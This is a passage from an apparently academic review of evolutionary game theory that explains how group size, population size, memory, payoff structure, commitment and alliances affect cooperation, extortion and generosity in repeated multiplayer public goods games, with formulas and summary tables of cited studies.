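Because the first kind of simulation included only five strategies, and not WSLS, Hilbe and colleagues ran a second kind in which a newcomer could use any memory-one strategy, with all 2*n* probabilities picked at random between 0 and 1. The population started as defectors, with *N* = 100, *r* = 2.4 and a weaker selection strength of β = 1. Newcomers were so rare that each either took over or died out before the next appeared. They tested ten million newcomers at each group size from three to seven.

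Average payoffs were close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups and dropped in larger ones. To find out which strategies were responsible, Hilbe and colleagues measured how much time the population spent among the 1 per cent of memory-one strategies closest to a given strategy. If selection had no effect, this would be about 1 per cent of the time.

The population spent more than 20 per cent of its time near WSLS in groups of three and four, and 12 per cent in groups of seven. The generous strategy exceeded 1 per cent only in small groups. ALLD and extortion became more successful as groups grew. With *r* = 2.4, WSLS is an equilibrium at every group size, so it probably declines because the population rarely reaches it, not because it becomes unstable.

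A strategy for seven players has 14 probabilities, and even the 1 per cent of strategies closest to WSLS are not very close to it. If closeness means straight-line distance, they typically differ from WSLS by about 0.4 in each probability, compared with 0.3 for three players. Many of the strategies counted as WSLS-like in the larger groups would not reliably restore cooperation after a mistake.

### A shortcut for calculating payoffs

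These simulations stopped at seven players because the transition table grows so quickly with group size. *State-clustering method of payoff computation in repeated multiplayer games* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shrinks the table by grouping players who use the same strategy. If new strategies appear rarely, the population never contains more than two at once. Suppose Ana plays in a group of ten in which four of her co-players use one strategy and five use the other. Memory-one players react only to the number of contributors, so it makes no difference which of the four or which of the five contributed. The next round depends only on whether Ana contributed, how many of the four did and how many of the five did, which gives 2 × 5 × 6 = 60 situations instead of 1,024.

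If *k* of the co-players use the first strategy, there are 2(*k* + 1)(*n* − *k*) situations, so the number grows with the square of the group size instead of doubling with each player. Twenty players give at most 220 situations instead of about a million. A ten-player simulation that would have taken at least two weeks took seven hours. If the population contains *m* strategies, the number grows roughly as $n^m$, which is manageable for small *m*. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) extends the method to games in which players can also sit out a round, by counting the cooperators, defectors and abstainers among the users of each strategy.

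Chen, Wu and colleagues used the method to repeat the all-strategies simulation for groups of two, five and ten, with a million newcomers per run. On average, players were likely to cooperate after a round in which most people had done the same thing and likely to defect after a mixed one, as WSLS players do. But this average strategy was closer to the generous ZD strategy than to WSLS, especially in large groups. Earlier work had found WSLS to be the most common strategy, and Chen, Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

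Part of it may come from comparing averages. WSLS consists only of zeros and ones, while generous strategies have many probabilities in between. Averaging the strategies of different residents also produces numbers in between, so a population that spent half its time at WSLS and half at something quite different could have an average that resembles neither. Hilbe and colleagues measured the time spent near each strategy, which is a more direct test.

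### Why the slope decides

Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, applied the shortcut to ZD strategies. They describe a strategy by a weight *w* instead of a slope, where

$$\pi_i - l = w\sum_{j\ne i}(\pi_j - l), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad s = \frac{1}{w\,(n-1)} .$$

A small *w* therefore means a slope close to 1, at which the player's payoff stays close to the others' average.

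They first asked the question that Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen had answered for pairs, namely which way a population of ZD players moves if it always follows the most profitable small change. Suppose everyone has slope *s* and baseline *l*, and Ana raises her own baseline by a small amount ε. The group's average payoff rises by ε/*n*. But Ana's baseline is now above that average, so she falls behind by κ times the difference. Her gain is

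$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n} - \kappa\left(\varepsilon - \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\right) = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-(n-1)\kappa}{n} = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-(n-2)w}{1+w}.$$

The last expression is Chen and colleagues' result. It is positive if *w* < 1/(*n* − 2), or equivalently if the slope *s* > (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1). Baselines rise until everyone is generous if the slope is above this boundary, and fall until everyone is an extortioner if it is below. Players with the same baseline all earn that baseline, so changing only the slope doesn't affect anyone's payoff, and the population keeps the slope it started with.

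The same boundary decides whether a generous strategy can resist a lone defector. The calculation also shows that the original dilemma reappears in the choice of baseline. Raising the baseline is a kind of contribution, because all *n* players share the gain in the group average while Ana alone bears the loss from falling behind. For pairs, the boundary is 0, so any positive slope leads to generosity. As groups grow, the range of slopes that leads to generosity narrows to values just below 1.

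In a finite population, Ana's generosity also helps a noticeable share of her competitors. Applying the same reasoning to a population of *N*, the slope has to exceed

$$\frac{N(n-2)+1}{(n-1)(N-1)} .$$

For pairs, this threshold is the 1/(*N* − 1) of Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, and for very large *N* it is Chen and colleagues' boundary. With groups of four, it is 0.68 in a population of 100 and 0.78 in a population of ten. If the whole population is a single group, the threshold is 1 and generosity can't spread, because falling behind one's group then means falling behind the population. For groups of six in a population of 100, it is 0.81, just above the slope of 0.8 in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. Six is also the group size at which generous players stopped being the most common type in those simulations.

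### How large a population generosity needs

The boundary concerns small changes in strategy. Chen and colleagues measured the likelihood of a larger jump, from ALLD to full generosity, in populations that contain only these two strategies. They kept *r*/*n* at 0.75 at every group size, set *w* to 1.1/(*n* − 1), which is a slope of 0.91, and let players make mistakes in 0.1 per cent of moves. New strategies were rare, so the population was nearly always uniform. The result therefore depends on whether a lone generous player is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a generous one.

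| Group size | Population size at which generosity dominates | Share of generous players needed to out-earn defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2% |
| 3 | 5 | 14% |
| 5 | 12 | 28% |
| 10 | never (tested up to 1,000) | 63% |

The last column follows from the payoff formula for a large population without mistakes. Generous players lose ground when their share of the population is below the listed value, so they have to reach it by chance. In pairs, a few players copying them by chance is enough. In groups of ten, generous players have to become a clear majority while earning less than everyone else.

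Generosity fails in groups of ten even though it would be stable once established. A slope of 0.91 is above the boundary of 0.89, and a lone defector in a generous group earns about 3 per cent less than the other members. That difference is small enough for defectors to invade with a short run of luck, whereas generous players need a long one to spread among defectors. A larger population does not help, because it makes long runs of luck rarer.

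These results don't need a catalyst, unlike those of Hilbe and colleagues, because the conditions are more favourable. In groups of four, a ratio of 0.75 means *r* = 3 instead of 2, and a slope of 0.91 leaves less to exploit than one of 0.8. With *r* = 2 and a slope of 0.8, the same comparison for groups of four favours ALLD in any population smaller than about 250, including the 100 that Hilbe and colleagues used.

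Chen and colleagues also matched extortioners against unconditional cooperators. Extortioners prevailed in populations of every size when groups were large, but only in very small populations when groups were small. This is unsurprising, because unconditional cooperators don't respond to what others do, so any strategy that contributes less than they do will exploit them. In groups of ten with *r* = 7.5, an extortioner among nine cooperators earns more than the 6.5 that each cooperator earns in an all-cooperator group, so it can spread without relying on chance.

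### Extortion that is really defection

Chen and colleagues then let random memory-one strategies try to invade populations of ZD players, one after another, and counted the attempts until one succeeded. If payoffs had no influence, this would take *N* attempts on average, so selection favours a strategy that withstands more. They also let each ZD strategy try to invade 100,000 randomly drawn populations.

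In groups of two, three and five, generous strategies withstood more than *N* invasion attempts in medium and large populations, and they did better with a slope close to 1 than with a lower one. In groups of ten, they withstood fewer than *N*. Extortioners showed the opposite pattern. In groups of ten, selection favoured them in populations of every size, and the more they extorted, the better they did. Chen and colleagues conclude that extortion benefits its user when it is severe but is a disadvantage when it is mild.

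The success of extortion in large groups seems to come from simple free-riding rather than a sophisticated strategy for exploiting partners. The harshest extortioner tested in groups of ten has *w* = 0.13, a slope of about 0.855, while ALLD has *w* = 0.1304, a slope of 0.852, in the same game. This extortioner is practically a free-rider, contributing only about 2 per cent as often as its average co-player does.

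In smaller groups the harshest extortioners did reciprocate, contributing about half as often as the average co-player in both pairs (*w* = 5) and groups of five (*w* = 0.3). In groups of ten, the milder extortioner (*w* = 0.122) contributed about 40 per cent as often as the average co-player and did worse than the harsher one. So the test shows that in groups of ten a strategy does better the closer it comes to never contributing, which is the familiar advantage of ALLD.

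The same applies, less strongly, to Hilbe and colleagues' result that larger groups favour "extortion and ALLD". Their extortioner, with a slope of 0.8, contributes about three quarters as often as its average co-player in a group of eight. But in a population of only extortioners and defectors, nobody contributes, so the two strategies behave the same and both earn 0. Which one is more common at a given moment depends on drift.

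### Does it matter how people copy?

Population size seems to have the same effect in other public goods simulations. Desheng Lin and Panfei Sun found in *The evolution of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Public Goods Games* that extortionate strategies can help cooperation in small populations but are easy to invade in large ones, where strategies that promote mutual cooperation win. When a zero-determinant player faced unconditional cooperators, a higher extortion factor promoted cooperation.

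All the results on groups above assume that anyone can meet anyone and that people copy those who earn more. The second assumption can matter a lot, at least in two-player games. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) had players on a network play the prisoner's dilemma only with their neighbours, and let ALLD, ALLC, Tit-for-Tat, WSLS and extortion compete. When players copied a neighbour, neither ALLC nor extortion survived, whatever the payoffs.

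They then switched to "myopic" updating, in which a player considers another strategy and tends to adopt it if it would earn more against the current neighbours, whether or not any of them uses it. All five strategies could now coexist if the temptation to defect was large enough or some players had many more neighbours than others. Defectors first appeared among WSLS players, and extortioners and Tit-for-Tat players then spread among the defectors by neutral drift, as they do in the well-mixed groups of Hilbe and colleagues.

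The drift step is common to both settings because it depends only on payoffs, and extortioners and defectors earn the same against each other under either rule. The next step depends on the rule. An extortioner's neighbours do best by cooperating, and a myopic player can discover this without an example to follow. A player who only copies must first see a cooperator earning more, but on a network a cooperator next to an extortioner always earns less from their game than the extortioner does.

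## Does cooperation always break down in large groups?

The simulations in which generosity failed beyond five or six players fit an older view that reciprocity cannot sustain cooperation in large groups. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made the classic case in 1988 with a model of reciprocators and defectors in a repeated group dilemma. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise the model as showing that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless relatedness is very high. According to Hilbe and colleagues, simulations that Christoph Hauert and Heinz Georg Schuster published in 1997 suggest the same, but those simulations stopped at five players.

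These results all depend on assumptions about the public good, the players' memory and the population. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

### Why reciprocators struggle to get started

Boyd and Richerson's reciprocators play threshold Tit-for-Tat. They contribute in the first round, and after that only if at least *k* of their co-players contributed in the previous round. Everyone else always defects (ALLD).

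Take the strictest rule, *k* = *n* − 1, in the public goods game with *c* = 1. A reciprocator who lands in a group with even one defector contributes once, which costs 1 − *r*/*n*, and then stops. In a group made up only of reciprocators, everyone goes on to earn *r* − 1 in every later round. If reciprocators make up a share *x* of a large population and groups form at random, a reciprocator's co-players are all reciprocators with probability $x^{n-1}$. With an average of *m* rounds per game, reciprocators therefore earn more than defectors if

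$$x^{\,n-1}(r-1)(m-1) > 1-\frac{r}{n}.$$

With *r* = 2 and 25 rounds, reciprocators must make up 28 per cent of the population to do as well as defectors in groups of four, 61 per cent in groups of eight and 84 per cent in groups of twenty. Cooperating for 25 rounds brings a large gain, but in big groups few players receive it unless nearly the whole population reciprocates.

A more tolerant rule helps a little. In groups of eight, reciprocators who tolerate one defector (*k* = 6) out-earn defectors when they make up between 49 and 86 per cent of the population. Above 86 per cent, so many groups have enough reciprocators to tolerate a defector that defecting pays again, and about 14 per cent of the population permanently defects. Reciprocators who tolerate two defectors out-earn defectors only between 45 and 55 per cent, and those who tolerate three never do. Pinheiro and colleagues report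 that earlier work on such strategies also found a best threshold for each group size.

### A public good that grows with the group

The figures above keep *r* at 2 for every group size, so each contribution yields the same total, which larger groups divide into smaller shares. This suits a resource that people use up, such as a fishery. Other goods, such as a flood warning, are worth as much to each member of a large group as to each member of a small one. For these goods, *r* grows in proportion to *n*, so *r*/*n* stays fixed.

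| Group size | Share of strict reciprocators needed, *r* = 2 | Share needed, *r* = 0.75*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 17% |
| 8 | 61% | 41% |
| 20 | 84% | 68% |

A fixed *r*/*n* lowers the hurdle at every size, although it still rises with the group.

Pinheiro and colleagues fixed *r*/*n* at 0.85 and simulated groups of two to ten in a population of 100, with games of 25 rounds on average and the 5 per cent error rate mentioned earlier. Players could use any deterministic rule based on the total number of contributors in the last round, which gives $2^{n+2}$ strategies, or 4,096 for groups of ten. At every group size, the population spent at least three quarters of its time using strategies that contribute after everyone contributed, and at least as much using strategies that contribute after nobody did. Most strategies defected after mixed rounds, though less uniformly as groups grew, so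 the overall pattern was the all-or-none rule (WSLS).

A group of ten using all-or-none does well when the error rate is 1 per cent, but not when it is 5 per cent. At the higher rate, all ten players carry out their intentions in only 60 per cent of rounds. Whenever somebody slips, everyone means to defect in the next round, so the group contributes about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a pair. All-or-none succeeds against other strategies in larger groups, but the level of cooperation still falls as groups grow.

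In groups of five, when error rates exceeded 10 per cent, the population moved towards looser strategies that also contribute after rounds in which nearly all players made the same choice.

Part of the success comes from the payoffs. In a group of ten with *r* = 8.5, a contribution costs the contributor only 0.15, while full cooperation earns each player 7.5. If Dev defects once against nine all-or-none players, he saves 0.15 but then loses a round of cooperation worth 7.5. But Pinheiro and colleagues found high levels of cooperation even with *r* = 2, in groups of five without errors, as long as the game went on for enough rounds.

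All-or-none also prevents ALLC from drifting into a cooperative population, which was one of the ways cooperation collapsed in the earlier simulations. Suppose one member of an all-or-none group always contributes. After someone first defects by mistake, the others defect while this player contributes, so the round is mixed and the others defect again, until this player also defects by mistake. With errors, ALLC therefore earns less than the all-or-none players and can't drift in.

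The choice of strategies matters too. Pinheiro and colleagues allowed only deterministic rules, which excluded pTFT and the generous and extortionate strategies because these contribute with intermediate probabilities. Chen, Wu and Wang included them and found that extortioners thrived in groups of ten even though *r*/*n* stayed at 0.75.

The two results are compatible because the strategies punish defection by very different amounts. Suppose Dev defects once in a group of ten. If the other nine are all-or-none players, they all withhold their next contribution, and Dev loses 9 × 0.75 = 6.75. If they are pTFT players, each withholds with probability 1/9, so on average they withhold one contribution between them and Dev loses 0.75. A larger group would not increase this immediate loss. Generous players withhold even less.

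A fixed slope also becomes more lenient as *r* rises with *n*. If *r*/*n* stays at 0.75, a generous player with a slope of 0.91 withholds 95 per cent as often as the co-player in a pair, 74 per cent as often as the average co-player in a group of five, and 40 per cent as often in a group of ten. As shown earlier, the slope that such a strategy needs to resist a lone defector does not depend on *r*, so a more productive public good doesn't help. The harshest extortioners in that study were little more than free-riders. They faced randomly drawn strategies, which on average do not reward a contribution, so withholding it saved them the cost.

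Hilbe and colleagues accept that a growing *r* can keep cooperation from breaking down, but they doubt that such growth is feasible in many cases, such as managing common resources.

### Getting past the hurdle by chance

The shares in the table are required only in a population so large that chance plays no part. In a finite population, a rare strategy can be copied by chance over a few rounds until it is common enough to be advantageous. In *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, Kurokawa and Ihara (2009) reconsider, for finite populations, the argument that direct reciprocity can't explain how cooperation emerges in large groups.

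A short calculation shows how much chance can do for the strict reciprocators. Suppose payoffs have only a weak influence on copying and the population, though finite, is much larger than a group. Selection then favours a single newcomer, in the sense that it takes over with a probability above 1/*N*, if its advantage over the residents is positive on average over all shares *x* from 0 to 1, with each share weighted by 1 − *x*. Small shares count most because a newcomer spends more of its time there. For the reciprocators, this gives

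$$m > 1 + \frac{n(n+1)\left(1-r/n\right)}{2(r-1)}.$$

With *r* = 2, selection favours a lone reciprocator if the game lasts more than 6 rounds in groups of four, 28 in groups of eight and 190 in groups of twenty. With *r* = 0.75*n*, the thresholds are 2.3, 2.8 and 4.8 rounds.

Chance can carry reciprocators to the share at which they gain an advantage if that share is no higher than 46 per cent in groups of four, 60 per cent in groups of eight and 75 per cent in groups of twenty. For pairs the limit is one third, which biologists call the one-third law. The limit rises with group size, but with *r* = 2 the share that reciprocators need rises faster. Games of 25 rounds are long enough to keep that share within the limit for groups of four, but just too short for groups of eight.

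Chance helps in this way only when selection is weak. If people reliably copy whoever earns more, a strategy that earns less until 60 per cent of players use it will almost never become that common, as with the generous players in Chen, Wu and Wang's groups of ten.

### Remembering more rounds

Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, asked how many strategies could keep a population cooperating. They call a cooperative strategy robust if no strategy that fails to sustain cooperation can invade it by selection. The more robust cooperative strategies there are relative to robust defecting ones, the more time an evolving population spends cooperating. In their model, players remember how many times they contributed over the last few rounds and how many times their co-players did in total, but not which co-players contributed or when. With four players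 and a memory of three rounds, each strategy needs only 40 probabilities, compared with 4,096 for a full record.

As groups grew, the share of robust cooperators fell and the share of robust defectors rose. A longer memory had the opposite effect. This asymmetry arises because punishing a rare defector among cooperators takes away a lot of payoff, while punishing a rare cooperator among defectors takes away little, since everyone was defecting anyway. With a longer memory, randomly drawn cooperators punish more effectively and randomly drawn defectors less effectively.

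Memory has less effect in large groups because a group's possible responses to an invader matter in proportion to *N* − *n*, the number of individuals outside the group. If the whole population plays in one group, the only robust cooperative strategies resemble Tit-for-Tat, and their cooperation breaks down when players make mistakes. But Stewart and Plotkin proved that robust cooperative strategies exist for any group size if the population is sufficiently larger than the group.

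They also let memory length evolve, starting from one round, in a population of ten with *r* = 1.2. When individuals played in pairs, memory lengthened, cooperators replaced defectors, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations and defectors remained the majority.

Memory lengthened even though a robust strategy resists every invader, regardless of the invader's memory. This happened because strategies that earn the same payoff drift in and replace robust ones. Some of these replacements are not robust, and players with longer memories are better at invading them.

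The comparison between two players and ten does not isolate the effect of group size, because the group of ten was also the entire population, which by itself rules out most cooperation, as explained earlier. The other simulations varied group size only for players who remember one round and varied memory only for pairs. It is therefore still unclear how much a longer memory would help groups of five or ten drawn from a population of thousands.

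Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, studied a strategy that summarizes the whole history of play in a single number. The number starts at 0, rises by one after a round in which both players acted the same way, and falls by one after a round in which they acted differently. The player cooperates only when the number is at a ceiling, and if the two players act differently in such a round, the number drops to 0 instead of falling by one. In the two-player donation game, where cooperating costs *c* and gives the partner *b*, it is an equilibrium for everyone to use this strategy if the ceiling is at least *c*/(*b* − *c*).

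When *b* is only 1.2 times *c*, the ceiling must be at least 5. Zhang and colleagues added a version with a ceiling of 8 or more to a population that could use any of the 65,536 deterministic strategies with a memory of two rounds, and cooperation rose sharply. They extended the strategy to three players and expect it to work with more.

Mistakes may limit cooperation in large groups. Suppose a group version of the strategy counts the rounds in which all members acted alike. If each player makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, two players act alike in 98 per cent of rounds, but ten players do so in only 90 per cent. With a ceiling of 8 on the count, the group of ten would cooperate for about ten rounds before someone made a mistake, then take about ten more to recover, so it would cooperate only about half the time.

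### Larger and more varied populations

Hilbe and colleagues ran their all-strategies simulations with a population of 100, very rare mutations and cooperation probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Nowak found these conditions unfavourable even for pairs. Pairs did far better in populations of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1 per cent.

Nowak measured how long populations stayed cooperative or defecting in a donation game with costs reaching at least 0.95 per unit of benefit. More mutation shortened the defecting periods at every population size, because a population keeps defecting until a strategy like Tit-for-Tat appears. Cooperative periods usually end when the population drifts towards ALLC. A higher mutation rate shortened them in a population of 100, but in populations of 500 and 1,000 it left them unchanged or lengthened them, up to a point.

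Nowak argues that a large population with frequent mutations contains a diverse mix of strategies, which slows the drift to ALLC. This makes sense because overly forgiving players lose nothing while everyone cooperates, but they lose a little when some members defect now and then, and stricter reciprocators do better. With strong selection and a population of 1,000, mutation rates between 0.5 and 5 per cent kept the population cooperative nearly all the time. At higher rates, random mutation outweighed selection. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 still cooperated at high rates even when the cost of cooperating was 0.997 of the benefit.

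Cooperation also depended on how mutations were generated. In Nowak's main simulations, each probability in a new strategy had a one in three chance of being almost 0 and a one in three chance of being almost 1. Drawing each probability evenly from the whole range, as Hilbe and colleagues did, greatly reduced cooperation.

Nowak's simulations cover only pairs, so the same process needs to be tested in groups, where there are two reasons to expect a smaller effect. First, good strategies are harder to find. With Nowak's way of drawing mutants, one in 81 two-player strategies is WSLS, but a seven-player strategy has 14 probabilities, so only one in 4.8 million is. A population of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1 per cent produces ten million mutants in a million generations, so WSLS would appear about twice. Similar strategies would appear more often and might be good enough, and the search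 is far easier with the much smaller set of rules in Pinheiro and colleagues' study. Second, a lone reciprocator in a defecting population has fewer chances to start cooperating. In a pair it needs only one other reciprocator, while a strict reciprocator in a group of seven needs six at once.

Some of the breakdown that Hilbe and colleagues found may still come from their small, uniform population. But they used the same settings at every group size, so those settings cannot account for the whole difference between small and large groups.

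### Who meets whom

In the models so far, groups form at random. Boyd and Richerson's exception for close relatives points to another possibility, that reciprocators meet each other more often than they would by chance.

Suppose reciprocators are rare, but each co-player of a reciprocator is independently another reciprocator with probability *f*. With *r* = 2 and a single round, contributors spread if *f* exceeds 33 per cent in groups of four, 43 per cent in groups of eight and 47 per cent in groups of twenty. With 25 rounds and the strict threshold rule, the figures are 20, 40 and 47 per cent. Repetition therefore helps in groups of four, but it helps little in groups of eight and not noticeably in groups of twenty, where even a high *f* rarely fills a whole group with reciprocators.

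But suppose some reciprocators stay together in whole groups, as a family that moves as a unit might, while the rest are each alone among defectors. Reciprocators then spread if about 3 per cent of them are in all-reciprocator groups, whether groups have eight or twenty members. Over 25 rounds, one such group earns enough to make up for many failed first moves by lone reciprocators.

*Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* models groups that exchange migrants. Conditional cooperators contribute in the first round, and in later rounds only if a large enough fraction of the group contributed in the previous round. They spread when rare if the migration rate is below a critical value. As the average number of rounds rises from 1 to 1,000, they can spread with more migration and less relatedness.

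Networks are another way to keep the same individuals together. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2026) presents a theory for arbitrary networks under weak selection and shows that public goods games can support cooperation on almost all of them. Star-shaped networks, in which one individual is linked to all the others, are especially favourable, although they would otherwise fail to produce cooperation. Wang and Su attribute the advantage partly to the separation into groups, which lets contributors benefit from their own contributions, and partly to the clustering of cooperators. Neither mechanism depends on players reacting to what others did in earlier rounds, so both differ from reciprocity.

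Extortion can last on networks too. In *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*, Shen, Gao and colleagues (2022) placed 2,000 individuals in a hypernetwork, whose links can each join more than two members. Most individuals belonged to only a few groups, while a small number belonged to many. The population started with equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and extortioners, and individuals copied neighbours with higher total payoffs. With groups of three, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, all three types survived. Defectors were the most common, but cooperators held a large share.

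Against an extortioner with a factor of 2, a cooperator earns 0.6 per round and a defector or another extortioner earns nothing, so cooperators tend to replace extortioners over time. Cooperation did better in small groups than in large ones. But group members played separate two-player games with one another, so an extortioner could respond to each partner individually. The study therefore shows the effect of having more partners, but it leaves out the main difficulty of a group dilemma, which is that a player must respond to everyone with the same move.

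| Assumption that changes | Effect on cooperation in larger groups | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *r* grows with *n* | Large help for all-or-none, little for generous ZD strategies with a fixed slope | Simulations by Pinheiro and colleagues and by Chen, Wu and Wang |
| Finite population, weak selection | Helps rare reciprocators, but with fixed *r* the game must last much longer as groups grow | Calculation for strict reciprocators, on the question Kurokawa and Ihara raised |
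| Longer memory | Helps small groups, and hardly helps when the group is the whole population | Proofs and simulations by Stewart and Plotkin |
| Larger population | More robust cooperative strategies at any group size | Stewart and Plotkin |
| More frequent mutation in a large population | Large help for pairs, with groups needing a separate test | Simulations by Nowak |
| Reciprocators stay together | Large help if whole groups form, little if co-players are independent draws | Calculation above, and the migration model in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* |
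| Individuals interact on a network | Can support cooperation on almost all networks under weak selection, without reciprocity | Theory by Wang and Su |

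## Can committed players or alliances steer the rest of the group?

In the simulations so far, every player was free to change strategy, and groups of more than about five usually ended up defecting unless the public good grew with the group. It might help such groups if one player kept the same strategy while the others adapted, or if several players agreed on a strategy and kept to it.

### One player who never changes strategy

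A player who commits to a strategy in effect moves first. Over many games, the others learn which replies give them the highest payoffs, so she can choose the strategy whose replies benefit her most. A player who adapts instead looks for the best reply to what the others are doing, which among defectors is usually to defect.

If Ana commits to a ZD strategy with a positive slope, her co-players together do best by contributing in every round, as they do against an extortioner. But they adapt one at a time, each in response to their own payoff, so they may not get there. For example, ALLD has a slope of 1/3 in a group of four with *r* = 2 and *c* = 1. Ana's three co-players would earn 0.5 each if all three contributed and 0 if none did. Yet each of them gains 0.5 by defecting, because nothing they do changes Ana's behaviour.

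In their 2015 study, Hilbe and colleagues tested commitment by having one player keep one of the five strategies from their earlier simulations (ALLD, ALLC, pTFT, and an extortionate and a generous strategy with a slope of 0.8). At each step, one of the other players tried another of the five and was more likely to switch to it the higher its payoff in the current group. Here players compared only their own payoffs from the two strategies, so earning more or less than the rest of the group made no difference. Each simulation ran for 100,000 steps.

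The committed player earned less in larger groups, whatever the strategy. In small groups, co-players tended to become cooperative when the committed player was an extortioner, a pTFT player or a generous player, but often became selfish when that player always defected or always cooperated. Committed players with a higher slope tended to earn more, and pTFT, which has the highest slope, earned the most. In groups of eight, the committed player's strategy had almost no influence.

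The payoff formula for groups of ZD players explains most of this. Suppose all of Ana's co-players have become generous, and Dev considers switching to ALLD.

| Ana's fixed strategy | Ana's payoff before Dev switches, *n* = 4 | Change in Dev's payoff if he switches, *n* = 4 | Change in Dev's payoff if he switches, *n* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0.69 | +0.07 | +0.27 |
| Extortionate | 0.88 | −0.24 | +0.18 |
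| pTFT | 1 | −0.48 | +0.12 |
| Generous | 1 | −0.31 | +0.20 |
| ALLC | 1 | +0.15 | +0.39 |

In a group of four, Dev loses by defecting if Ana reciprocates in any of the three ways, and he loses most if she uses pTFT. In a group of eight, he gains by defecting whatever she does, because she is only one of his seven co-players and the six generous ones react too weakly to make defection unprofitable.

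Extortion is also a worse commitment than fairness here. Generous co-players cut back a little when an extortioner contributes less than they do, so the extortioner gets 0.88, while a pTFT player gets 1. A pTFT player loses almost nothing if the commitment fails and the others keep defecting.

In the test, the co-players could use only zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, which respond to a defection in small, even steps. An all-or-none player withholds a whole contribution as soon as one person defects, and a committed player can do the same.

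### When one player can deter everybody

Li and Hao (2018), in *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games*, looked for strategies that limit what each opponent can earn, instead of fixing a relation between the user's payoff and the opponents' average. They call a memory-one strategy cooperation enforcing if its user starts by contributing, keeps contributing as long as everyone does, and ensures that either everyone contributes permanently or every opponent earns less than under full cooperation.

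Such strategies exist only if *r* is greater than *n*/2. Suppose Dev always defects and everyone else except Ana always contributes. Dev saves 1 − *r*/*n* per round by not contributing. Ana can take away at most her own contribution, which is worth *r*/*n* to him, so she can deter him only if *r*/*n* is more than half.

With four players and *r* = 3, full cooperation pays 2. If Dev defects while the other two players contribute, he gets 2.25 in a round when Ana contributes and 1.5 when she doesn't, so to deter him she has to contribute in fewer than two thirds of rounds. She can still be quite forgiving. Under Li and Hao's conditions, she can keep contributing with probability 0.75 after a single defection, provided that once she stops, she starts again with a probability below 0.5 while Dev is the only other defector. With *r* = 2, Dev gets at least 1 whatever she does, which is what full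 cooperation pays, so no strategy of hers can deter him.

Grim Trigger, which stops contributing for good after the first defection, and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) are both special cases of these strategies. If no opponent can earn more than full cooperation pays, a colluding group of opponents can't average more than that either. In simulations, Li and Hao found that the strategies promoted cooperation even among learning players who colluded.

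The condition is demanding, though. With *r* = 2, the strategy works only in groups of two or three, and in a group of twenty, *r* must be above 10. Li and Hao mention that economists commonly run experiments with *r* between 0.3*n* and 0.75*n*, so the condition excludes the lower part of that range.

### Players who agree on a strategy

If one player is too weak to steer the group, several can act together. Hilbe and colleagues define an alliance as a set of players who agree on a common ZD strategy. The other players, called outsiders, may do anything, including form an alliance of their own. The 2014 preprint has one kind of alliance, and the journal version has two. In a strategy alliance, the members share a rule but apply it separately, so some may contribute in a round while others don't. In a synchronized alliance, they all make the same move.

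Let *k* be the number of allies, $\pi_A$ their average payoff and $\pi_{-A}$ the average payoff of the *n* − *k* outsiders. Both kinds of alliance enforce a relation of the familiar form:

$$\pi_{-A} = s_A\,\pi_A + (1-s_A)\,l.$$

A synchronized alliance is in effect one player whose contribution counts *k* times. In a strategy alliance, each ally enforces a relation with the average of all the other players, and adding up the *k* relations gives the one above. If every ally uses the slope *s*, the alliance's effective slope is

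$$s_A = \frac{s(n-1)-(k-1)}{n-k}.$$

In a group of four, a single extortioner with a slope of 0.8 earns 1.25 times as much as the others on average. Two allies who both use this strategy have an effective slope of 0.7 and earn 1.43 times as much as the two outsiders. Three allies have an effective slope of 0.4 and earn 2.5 times as much as the one outsider. Each extortioner follows the same rule in all three cases, but allies respond partly to other extortioners, who are also holding back.

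### Why allies have to pay attention to each other

Members of an extortionate strategy alliance must compare their payoffs with their allies' as well as the outsiders'. Suppose Ana and Ben are allies in a group of four with *r* = 2, and in one round only Ben contributes. Ana, Cleo and Dev each earn 0.5. If Ana compares her payoff only with Cleo's and Dev's, they have done as well as she has. An extortioner can't allow that, so she would have to contribute less, which is impossible because she already contributes nothing. If she also counts Ben's payoff of −0.5, the others' average falls to 0.17, and she doesn't need to contribute less.

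Ana can use weights to control how much attention she pays. Let $w_A$ be the weight she gives to each ally's payoff and $w_O$ the weight she gives to each outsider's, with all the weights adding up to 1. The effective slope is then

$$s_A = \frac{s-(k-1)\,w_A}{1-(k-1)\,w_A},$$

which is the earlier formula when all the weights are 1/(*n* − 1). For the harshest extortion an alliance can enforce, each ally needs at least as much weight as each outsider.

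A small alliance may be able to fix the outsiders' average payoff only if its members give each other more weight than they give outsiders. With ten players and *r* = 2, the outsiders average at least 0.6 when all members of a three-player alliance contribute and at most 0.4 when none does. If the three allies moved together, they could therefore hold that average anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. But if they weight everyone equally, they partly undo each other's moves, and an alliance needs at least four members to fix the outsiders' payoff. Three can cover the whole range if they give each ally at least 1.4 times the weight of an outsider. The more weight allies give each other, the more closely they copy one another, until they behave almost like a synchronized alliance. This requires them to see who contributed, not only how many did.

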